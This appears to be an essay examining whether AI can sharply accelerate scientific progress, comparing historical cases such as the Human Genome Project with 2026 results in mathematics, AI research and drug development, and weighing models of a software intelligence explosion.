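Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. By their account, people expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say this happened because researchers kept finding and removing bottlenecks, and better methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the final two years.

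The project's dates are correct. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US institute that helped lead the project, work began in 1990 with a target of 2005, and researchers finished two years early, in 2003, partly because they had invested in better technology. The saving is less certain, because NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* gives a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, while the fact sheet puts the total close to the planned $3 billion and notes that exact accounting across several countries was difficult.

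Yudkowsky and Soares place the rapid progress too late. Researchers produced most of the sequence in roughly fifteen months, before they announced a draft covering 90 per cent of the genome in June 2000. When the project ended almost three years later, in April 2003, coverage had risen only to 92 per cent, although researchers had also reduced the number of gaps from more than 150,000 to fewer than 400.

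The Human Genome Project finished in thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, a speedup factor of only 1.15. This understates the effect of better machines, because the planners had already counted on some improvement. With the methods of 1990, the work would have taken far longer than fifteen years. Some of the acceleration came from competition rather than thinking. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome first, and the public project responded by setting itself an earlier deadline.

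Better instruments also take time to develop. After the project ended, planners expected that new sequencing technologies might take 5 to 10 years to develop, according to an archived page from ORNL, a US government laboratory. The missing 8 per cent of the genome took even longer to sequence because it included long repetitive stretches that the machines of 2003 could not read reliably. Another group of researchers completed the sequence only in March 2022. Sequencing the complete genome therefore took 32 years, more than twice as long as planned. Reasoning alone could not have revealed the missing letters in 2003, although a better reasoner might have invented the necessary machines earlier.

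Later advances in sequencing support Yudkowsky and Soares more than the two years saved by 2003 do. A modern machine can sequence a person's genome in about a day, nearly 5,000 times faster than the original project. Its task is easier because it can use the project's sequence as a guide, but the project still took thirteen years because of the machines people had, not because of the chemistry of DNA.

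Sequencing was unusually easy to accelerate in this way because laboratories can divide it up. Twice as many machines can read about twice as many letters in the same time, and the order in which they read them hardly matters.

### Delays that remain

The examples of the genome and the bacteria suggest that better reasoning can remove much of the delay caused by a poorly chosen test, slow or scarce instruments, or the working hours of laboratory staff. It can remove the whole delay if the answer is already in old data but nobody has looked for it.

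Researchers who need many examples of a rare event can shorten the wait somewhat. Physicists at Fermilab recorded the first possible signs of the top quark in 1992 but announced the discovery only in 1995, after the accelerator had produced enough collisions to rule out a coincidence. A better analysis might have needed fewer collisions. A more powerful accelerator would have produced them faster, but physicists would have had to build it first.

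Better reasoning speeds up research least when researchers need to measure what happens over a long time. Giving a drug to 10,000 people for one year produces as many patient-years of data as giving it to 1,000 people for ten years, but only the longer trial can show a side effect that appears in the tenth year. To predict that side effect from a shorter trial, researchers need an early sign of it, such as a change in the blood, and evidence that the sign is reliable. Getting that evidence usually requires having followed an earlier group of patients for ten years.

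Because these delays vary so much between fields, a single thinking share for all of science isn't very useful. If the thinking share matters as much as the argument implies, AI should have achieved more by 2026 in fields with shorter delays. Comparing mathematics, AI research and medicine provides a rough test of this.

### Mathematics waits for no experiment

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can focus. It implies that a wave can stay extremely concentrated only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which computers can check each step. The proof depends on a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*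 ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs").

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around in a regular way. The problem is whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles must have a smaller subspace, other than the single point zero, that it never moves points out of. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), emphasises that the paper is five pages long.

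Checking the proof was also quick. Within four days, an outside group had rebuilt the computer version of the proof and run it through three different proof checkers, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). The group also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original question. By contrast, when the mathematician Per Enflo circulated a long argument for the opposite answer in 2023, specialists had no equally quick way to settle whether it was correct, and it never won general acceptance.

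An open problem's age does not measure how long people would have needed to solve it, so dividing that age by the time an AI took does not give a speedup factor. When AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* contrasted 80 years of fruitless human struggle with "a straightforward query to a chatbot". If the query took an hour, this division would give a factor of about 700,000.

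Perhaps hardly anyone was working on the problem for most of those years. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, describes a typical case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved that a certain quantity in quantum computing shrinks at a moderate rate, but left open whether it shrinks exponentially. It became one of his favourite problems, and he always meant to return to it. In 2026, OpenAI's system proved that the quantity does shrink exponentially. We can't use those ten years to estimate how long Yuen would have taken if he had worked on nothing else.

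The AI also started from what people had already done. Yuen notes that the proof begins where his paper ended and continues with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. For local smoothing, OpenAI's models could draw on 35 years of partial results. A fair comparison would start people and AI from the same point. The human time would then be the years mathematicians would still have needed after October 2026, which nobody can observe now that the problem is solved.

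That remaining time may sometimes have been short. In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. If human mathematicians were close to a solution, the AI may have saved only months or a few years, however old the problem was.

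Finally, the calculation leaves out the AI's failed attempts. A month before OpenAI's proof, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem and made little progress. If an AI company tries a thousand problems and announces the fifty it solves, the time spent on the other 950 belongs in the total. To measure the speedup, researchers could list open problems in advance, count all the time an AI spends on them, and compare how quickly it solves them with how quickly mathematicians had been solving similar problems.

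The speedup on particular problems may still be very large. Seven years after the two-dimensional proof, mathematicians had not proved local smoothing in higher dimensions. If they had needed another seven years and OpenAI's model had needed a week, the factor would be about 365. But mathematicians also want to understand the proofs. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls OpenAI's manuscripts "raw research data" and explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Yuen expected to need some time to digest the proof of his own problem, and found the AI's account of its reasoning interesting but opaque. Understanding a proof also consists of thinking, so AI might speed that up too, but people cannot absorb proofs as fast as AI can produce them.

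### AI research waits for computers

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which can take minutes to months. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well an AI chooses such experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, the same coding agent always ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so the model's own programming skill made little difference.

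Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. If waiting time is proportional to the computing power used, that would cut the wait to about 43 per cent of its length. This directly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a better reasoner needs less experimental time to learn the same thing.

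The result also makes some forecasts of fast progress easier to defend. If waiting time is cut by a factor of 2.3, Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup requires that thinking take up 95.6 per cent of research time, instead of about 98 per cent. That is still very high for a field in which people wait for training runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the models of that December were less than a quarter as efficient as the best experts. Another year at this rate would make the models 16 times as efficient as they are now, but each question needs some minimum amount of computation, so the trend must eventually slow. The study also covered only eight tasks, which had to be short enough for people to attempt, whereas companies may spend months on a single large training run.

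OpenAI's record shows faster progress on a much larger scale. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Researchers would have expected a slowdown, based on the usual relationship between loss and computing power.

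If the whole acceleration came from AI doing the researchers' thinking, and the experiments took as long as before, a sevenfold speedup would require a thinking share of at least 86 per cent. If the AI also cut the waiting as much as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, 67 per cent would be enough. However, OpenAI may also have used more computers, better chips or better data, and one major improvement in training could make several months look exceptional. Pretraining loss is also only one measure of progress. Kwa's much lower estimate, that AI had sped up AI research about 1.8 times overall, measures something different.

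AI research has an unusual advantage over other experimental fields because its instruments run software. When researchers find a way to train models with half the computation, every later experiment with that method takes half as long or costs half as much. Biologists can improve their instruments too, but better software can't shorten the time a mouse takes to mature.

### Medicine waits for patients

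Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that a drug normally has to pass before regulators approve it (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

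Finding the drug was much quicker. Insilico took about eighteen months to get from a biological target to a molecule worth testing further, which it chose in early 2021. If regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, the search will have taken about 14 per cent of the total time. An AI that completed the search instantly would have sped up the whole process by a factor of less than 1.2. This is only one drug, and the search took a small share of the time partly because AI had already shortened it. But the example shows how little is left to gain from faster drug design if testing takes just as long.

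A better reasoner could still shorten the testing somewhat by helping researchers recruit patients faster, measure small changes more precisely, or plan the next trial before the last one ends. But lung function in this disease declines over months and years, so researchers cannot learn in a week whether a drug slows the decline. They also cannot expect results as quickly as in the COVID vaccine trials, which were fast partly because so many people were catching the virus that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared.

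Long trials delay each new drug, but they do not limit how many arrive each year. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Suppose a company tests ten drugs at once and each takes ten years. At the usual success rate, it gets one new drug per decade. If AI chose the candidates so well that half succeeded, the company would get five. Medical progress could therefore speed up a lot after an initial wait, even if each trial took as long as before.

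The gain is smaller when researchers have to see how one drug affects patients before they can design the next. Ten successive four-year trials take forty years, even if the thinking between them takes no time.

### More hypotheses than tests

A survey suggests that many scientists already have this problem. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. Someone who spent those hours on more of the same work would get about 1.2 times as much done in a 40-hour week.

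About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Extra hypotheses can speed up progress even when the backlog of untested ones is growing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI increases the number it thinks of from ten to twenty. Ten a year will go untested, but the laboratory can now test the ten most promising. How much this helps depends on how well the scientists, or the AI, can tell in advance which hypotheses are likely to be right. If they choose at random, progress will be no faster than before.

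### Comparing the fields

The results roughly follow the order we would expect from the share of each field's work that is thinking. By late 2026, AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. In AI research, it chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, and one measure of progress had accelerated sevenfold. In medicine, a drug that AI had helped to find by 2021 was still years from approval. This pattern would be surprising if thinking limited the speed of progress equally in all three fields.

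However, we cannot work out the thinking share in any of these fields from this comparison. A solved conjecture, a fall in pretraining loss and an approved drug cannot be measured in a common unit, so nobody can say how many times faster mathematics has become than medicine. AI companies also chose famous mathematical problems partly to demonstrate their models, and they announce successes more readily than failures.

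Answers are also easier to check in mathematics than in medicine. The proof checker Lean can find an error in a proof within minutes, so an AI can correct it and try again thousands of times. Developers can also use this feedback to train better models, by generating any number of problems and automatically rewarding correct solutions. AI may therefore be better at reasoning about mathematics than about disease, and would then achieve more in mathematics even if thinking made up the same share of the work in both fields.

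These two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is behind in medicine mainly because patients take years to respond, more intelligent models will help only as far as they can shorten or avoid trials. If AI is behind mainly because developers have had too few checked answers to train it on, it could improve quickly once developers find other ways to teach it. Fields that need no experiments but whose answers are hard to check would help show which explanation matters more. If an AI excelled at proving theorems but was no better than people at interpreting historical documents, that would suggest that checking matters a great deal.

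Evidence from medicine also lags behind current AI, because trials take so long. The drug that entered Phase 3 in September 2026 came from the systems of around 2020, while the mathematical proofs came from models only months old. If the models of 2026 are much better at choosing drugs, the evidence from large trials will not arrive until the 2030s.

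## Whether a bound from the past applies to future AI

Even if historians proved that an AI could have sped up physics by at most a factor of five between 1900 and 1925, that limit would apply to the next twenty-five years only if researchers still divided their time between thinking and waiting as physicists did then. The AI would also have to stay equally capable throughout.

### What has changed since 1900

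Some changes since 1900 raise the upper bound on the speedup, and others lower it:

| Change | Effect on the upper bound |
|---|---|
| More stored data | Higher, for questions the data can answer |
| Cheap simulation | Higher, where scientists know the governing laws well enough |
| Automated laboratories | Higher, unless the process under study is itself slow |
| Harder remaining problems | Higher if they need more thought, lower if they need more experiments |
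| Costlier instruments | Lower |

Human researchers also have new tools such as simulation and automation, and the speedup factor compares an AI with people who use them. But when these tools reduce waiting, thinking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so a faster thinker can save a larger fraction of that time.

Harder problems slow down both people and AI, so they can raise or lower the bound, depending on whether they add more thinking or more waiting. If a discovery needs a year of thinking and a year of waiting, faster thinking alone can at most double the speed. The bound rises to 11 times if the next discovery needs ten years of thinking and one of waiting, but falls to 1.1 times if it needs one year of thinking and ten of waiting. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is compatible with the bound rising or falling.

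Particle physics experiments have become larger and slower to build. The gold-foil apparatus of 1909 fitted on a bench, whereas the Large Hadron Collider recorded its first collisions in 2009, 15 years after CERN approved it.

Protein research has moved in the first direction. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion working hours to determine the shapes of the some 200 million proteins that AlphaFold predicted in one year. That amounts to nearly two million researchers working full-time for 80 years. At the average pace that produced the 170,000 structures in AlphaFold's training data, the work would have taken nearly 60,000 years. But a predicted shape leaves out details that experiments reveal, such as other molecules attached to the protein, and biologists still have to find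 out what the protein does. Neither 80 nor 60,000 is therefore a speedup factor for biology.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on how fast AI research effort is growing. Developers have been increasing the computing power of the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, the price for a better model was about four cents, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The supply of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Combined, these last two rates mean developers could run 25 times as many AI researchers of a given ability each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about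 4 per cent a year.

The forecast decade starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. In the paper's conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing at that point and AI does not set off a cycle of self-improvement. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

The growth in research effort that the forecast needs depends on the idea production equation, where λ describes how much parallel researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows steadily, technology grows λ/β times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so 4 per cent growth in research effort gives 1.25 per cent growth in technology. To make technology grow ten times faster, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40 per cent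 a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment.

Critics object that the comparison with human researchers includes improvements in AI's chips and software but only the number of people, even though people also get better computers every year. Critics also doubt that the trends will last. The cost of sequencing a genome, for example, fell very quickly for some years and then much more slowly. If algorithms stopped improving, investors might stop paying for chips, and both growth rates would fall.

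The conclusion can hold even if much of this criticism is right, because it does not depend on the comparison with people or on 25-fold growth. AI research effort would grow about 10,000-fold in a decade if it grew only 2.5-fold a year. In 2025, critics could also object that language models had not noticeably sped up any science, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that objection out of date.

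The 10,000-fold requirement is easier to dispute. If λ is 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, the initial jump must be 100,000-fold, and the same method gives a total requirement of 2.9 million. The 40 per cent growth rate stays the same because β has to fall in proportion to λ to fit the same history. The conservative scenario still exceeds the new total, but not if we multiply that total by ten again to allow for experiments.

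In a footnote that credits the idea to Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up technology only about thirteenfold. That would still be enough for their case, but the formula leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They grant that the case "no longer seems clear" once this is included.

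Another footnote accounts for equipment by multiplying thinking to the power 0.7 by equipment to the power 0.3. If equipment does not grow, thinking must grow about 7,400-fold, which is within the 10,000. But in this formula enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, so there is no upper bound. In Jones's model, by contrast, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half the tasks people do. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of formula than on the growth rates.

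History is little help in choosing. The conservative scenario assumes that research effort grows by 400 per cent a year, but the estimates of β it uses come from 1930 to 2015, when effort grew by about 4 per cent a year.

### Few precedents

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk, Tom Davidson explains why it is hard to predict how much AI would speed up AI progress. An economist may expect bottlenecks to limit progress to two or three times its usual pace, however much thinking AI contributes. Someone who simply counts inputs may expect ten times the pace or more. To settle the question, researchers would need past cases in which a field suddenly got far more thinking while its other inputs stayed the same, and somebody measured how much faster it then moved, but Davidson knows of hardly any.

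A comment under the talk suggests three candidates. In 2007, the Galaxy Zoo project began asking volunteers to classify photographs of galaxies. More than 250,000 people eventually took part, and they classified about 900,000 galaxies in less than a year. In the 1980s and 1990s, several thousand physicists and mathematicians moved into finance and developed new ways of pricing options. University computer science departments grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s. The speedup factors the comment gives for all three are a chatbot's guesses.

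Davidson finds the first two cases useful and rejects the third because the computers improved at the same time. The same objection seems to apply to finance, where computers also became much faster in those decades. Galaxy Zoo is the cleanest case because the photographs already existed and the volunteers only had to look at them. It shows how quickly extra labour can use up stored data, but not how quickly it can advance a field that is short of data. Sorting galaxies by shape is also much easier than explaining them.

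The comment also mentions a case that suggests the opposite. Far more people work on AI in universities and open-source projects than at the leading companies, yet they seem to make less progress, presumably because they have fewer computers for experiments. But the companies also hire many of the best researchers and keep some of their methods secret, which could explain part of the difference.

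### Amodei's reading of biology's past

Amodei argues from the history of one field, biology. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei gives several reasons. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the successful projects were small or seemed unpromising at first. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Some came years later than they could have. His example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could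 use it this way.

The CRISPR lag is shorter if it is counted from the last of the discoveries behind the tool rather than the first. In 1987, researchers noticed only some strange repeated DNA in a bacterium. In 2005, three groups found that some of the DNA between such repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that this DNA protected bacteria from them. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group reported another essential part of the system in 2011. Little more than a year later, in 2012, Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues turned the system into a tool that could cut DNA at a chosen place.

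Amodei could reply that a better reasoner would have suspected much earlier that the repeats mattered and ordered the experiments at once. The 2005 finding supports this, since it came from searching existing data. But the 25 years included a good deal of laboratory work, so the delay doesn't show that better reasoning could have saved all 25. The argument from repeated success has a similar weakness, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and a better laboratory for the next.

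Amodei has since repeated the forecast and expects the AI it depends on to arrive soon. In February 2026, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced as he expected, give or take a year or two. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the established relationship between computing power and ability held for another year or two. In September, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) ("Anthropic CEO Amodei predicts that cancer, heart disease and other major diseases may be history within 10 years").

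In November, he went further, saying in a video for investors in Anthropic's planned share sale that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Reece 2026, *Disease relics*).

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 essay made its timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first and set different goals for the four diseases. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038, and part of that range is later than the new deadline. The new claim is also stronger, because the essay was mainly about how soon biologists would make discoveries, while a disease becomes a relic only after companies have tested and made the treatments and patients everywhere have received them.

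### An AI that improves itself

The forecasts so far treat the AI's advantage as a fixed multiple, or as one that grows at a steady rate. An AI that improves itself could make that assumption wrong. If a century's worth of work consists entirely of thinking, an AI that thinks ten times faster than people finishes it in ten years. If the AI's speed also doubles every year, it finishes in three years and completes a second century's worth in the following eleven months. The speedup is 33 for the first century and about 110 for the second, so neither figure describes the AI in general.

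If each century's worth of work includes ten years of experiments that nobody can shorten, an AI needs at least ten years to do a century's worth, however fast it becomes. Self-improvement therefore raises an upper bound on the speedup that is based on waiting only if the AI also gets better at avoiding the wait.

AI research might progress faster than a bound from the past would allow. Davidson notes that OpenAI predicted a model's performance from experiments that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power, so researchers can learn from small, quick runs. Training time is also flexible. A company that finds software improvements worth a factor of 10,000 can train its next model for one month instead of three and still gain a factor of 3,333.

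Amodei expects AI to improve itself but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, objects that Amodei seems to picture AI staying a little above the best humans for five to ten years but gives no argument that it would stop there.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data to address this question. It assumes that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a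 half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows.

The report measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer |
| 1 | Same length |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter |
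| 3 | 37% shorter |

Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for how little data game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these figures suggest acceleration, but the range for computer vision includes values that would mean a slowdown. The estimates also come from narrow kinds of software, and the one for vision measures research effort only roughly, by the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even.

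Progress could be fast even with r below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better within a year before slowing down.

In 2026, Forethought considered whether a shortage of data would prevent the acceleration. Today's models learn current methods of AI research from millions of human-written web pages and programs. No such material exists for a method that an AI has just invented, so the AI may be worse at using its own methods than human ones. Developers also improve training data by paying experts for examples of good work, but this will not help once AI is better than the experts.

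Forethought argues that these problems slow every step but do not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise go from human level to somewhat above it in four months, and from there to superintelligence in one. If the lack of data makes each step take 50 per cent longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks. The second step is still four times faster than the first.

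This depends on the handicap being about the same at each step. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 18 per cent less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 22 per cent with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap. One is that every new method starts without a library of human explanations. But later methods might be more complicated and need more examples.

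Forethought takes a shortage of computing power more seriously. Some software improvements help only in larger training runs. If progress would have been half as fast without the growth in computing power, the estimate of r also falls by half, from 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion.

### Thorstad's case and its target

Thorstad argues against a more extreme outcome, in which AI becomes many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. Harris's summary of his argument lists bottlenecks as well as diminishing returns among the reasons. AI depends on many components, and a single one that is hard to improve could hold back the rest. Commenters on the summary reply that AI developers can often substitute one input for another. If data is scarce, developers can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power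 to generate more.

Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

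Whether a linear gain looks disappointing depends on the unit of measurement, as with Moore's law. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

Thorstad treats diminishing returns as a reason to demand strong arguments for an intelligence explosion, not as proof that one is impossible. He says the existing arguments are too weak. David Chalmers, for instance, argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that examples can show this only for some levels of intelligence, while an explosion requires it to hold at every level along the way.

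He also distinguishes accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. A century of progress in a decade needs only accelerated growth. Thorstad could therefore be right that AI will not leave human intelligence far behind within months, even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about a century of progress in a decade.

### Limits that do not depend on the period

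A bound based on physics or mathematics would apply to future AI better than one based on how scientists used to work. The most common candidate is the limit on prediction. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days. This limit was the same in 1900, and no amount of intelligence removes it.

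Sotala accepts such limits in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* but argues that they put no meaningful upper bound on AI's abilities, because people are not close to reaching them. In a large forecasting contest on world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Few of the best participants were experts on the questions, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala suggests that an AI could do better still by considering more causes at once than a person can hold in mind.

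The contest shows that ordinary forecasters were well below the limit, but not how far below it the best forecasters were. Sotala's conclusion is also about what AI could eventually do. An AI with no practical limit on its abilities could still have to wait for a drug trial to finish.

Sotala thinks an AI could often learn without waiting, because existing records can provide feedback. Chess players improve by covering up the next move in a published game, guessing it and then checking. An AI could use recorded conversations in the same way to test its predictions about people. This works well for questions whose answers are in the records, and there are more such questions now than in 1900.

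### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests a different approach, which starts by choosing one technology and defining it exactly, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The forecaster then states assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, the forecaster estimates the time or resources these workers would need.

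Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

This method avoids several problems with the historical argument. The forecaster doesn't need an overall rate of progress or have to decide whether 1925 was a typical year. The answer doesn't depend on a measure such as economic output, which might grow a hundredfold whether or not anyone had built the probe. The forecaster can also change one assumption at a time, such as how fast the AI workers think, and see whether the date moves. If making them think a hundred times faster hardly changes the date, something other than thinking is delaying the technology.

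The estimates can also apply to AI that nobody knows how to describe. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A workable plan for the expert-level AIs therefore sets a lower bound on the speedup from smarter AIs, but not an upper bound.

Epoch AI points to past successes of this kind of planning. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how to calculate a rocket's top speed from its exhaust speed and the share of its weight that was fuel. If we ignore air resistance and gravity, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second can reach 8 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of a satellite, only if it starts about 7 times as heavy as it finishes. If the exhaust is half as fast, the rocket must start about 55 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could reach space and that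 gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before engineers achieved it.

Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because they worked. The examples also show the limits of a good plan. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and he could not have calculated that delay from his equation. Engineers had to build pumps, engines and guidance systems, and many of their rockets exploded.

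To estimate how long a technology will take to develop, a forecaster still has to guess how many prototypes will fail, how long each test will take and how much of this work a better reasoner could skip. For most technologies, the best evidence on those questions is how long similar projects took in the past.
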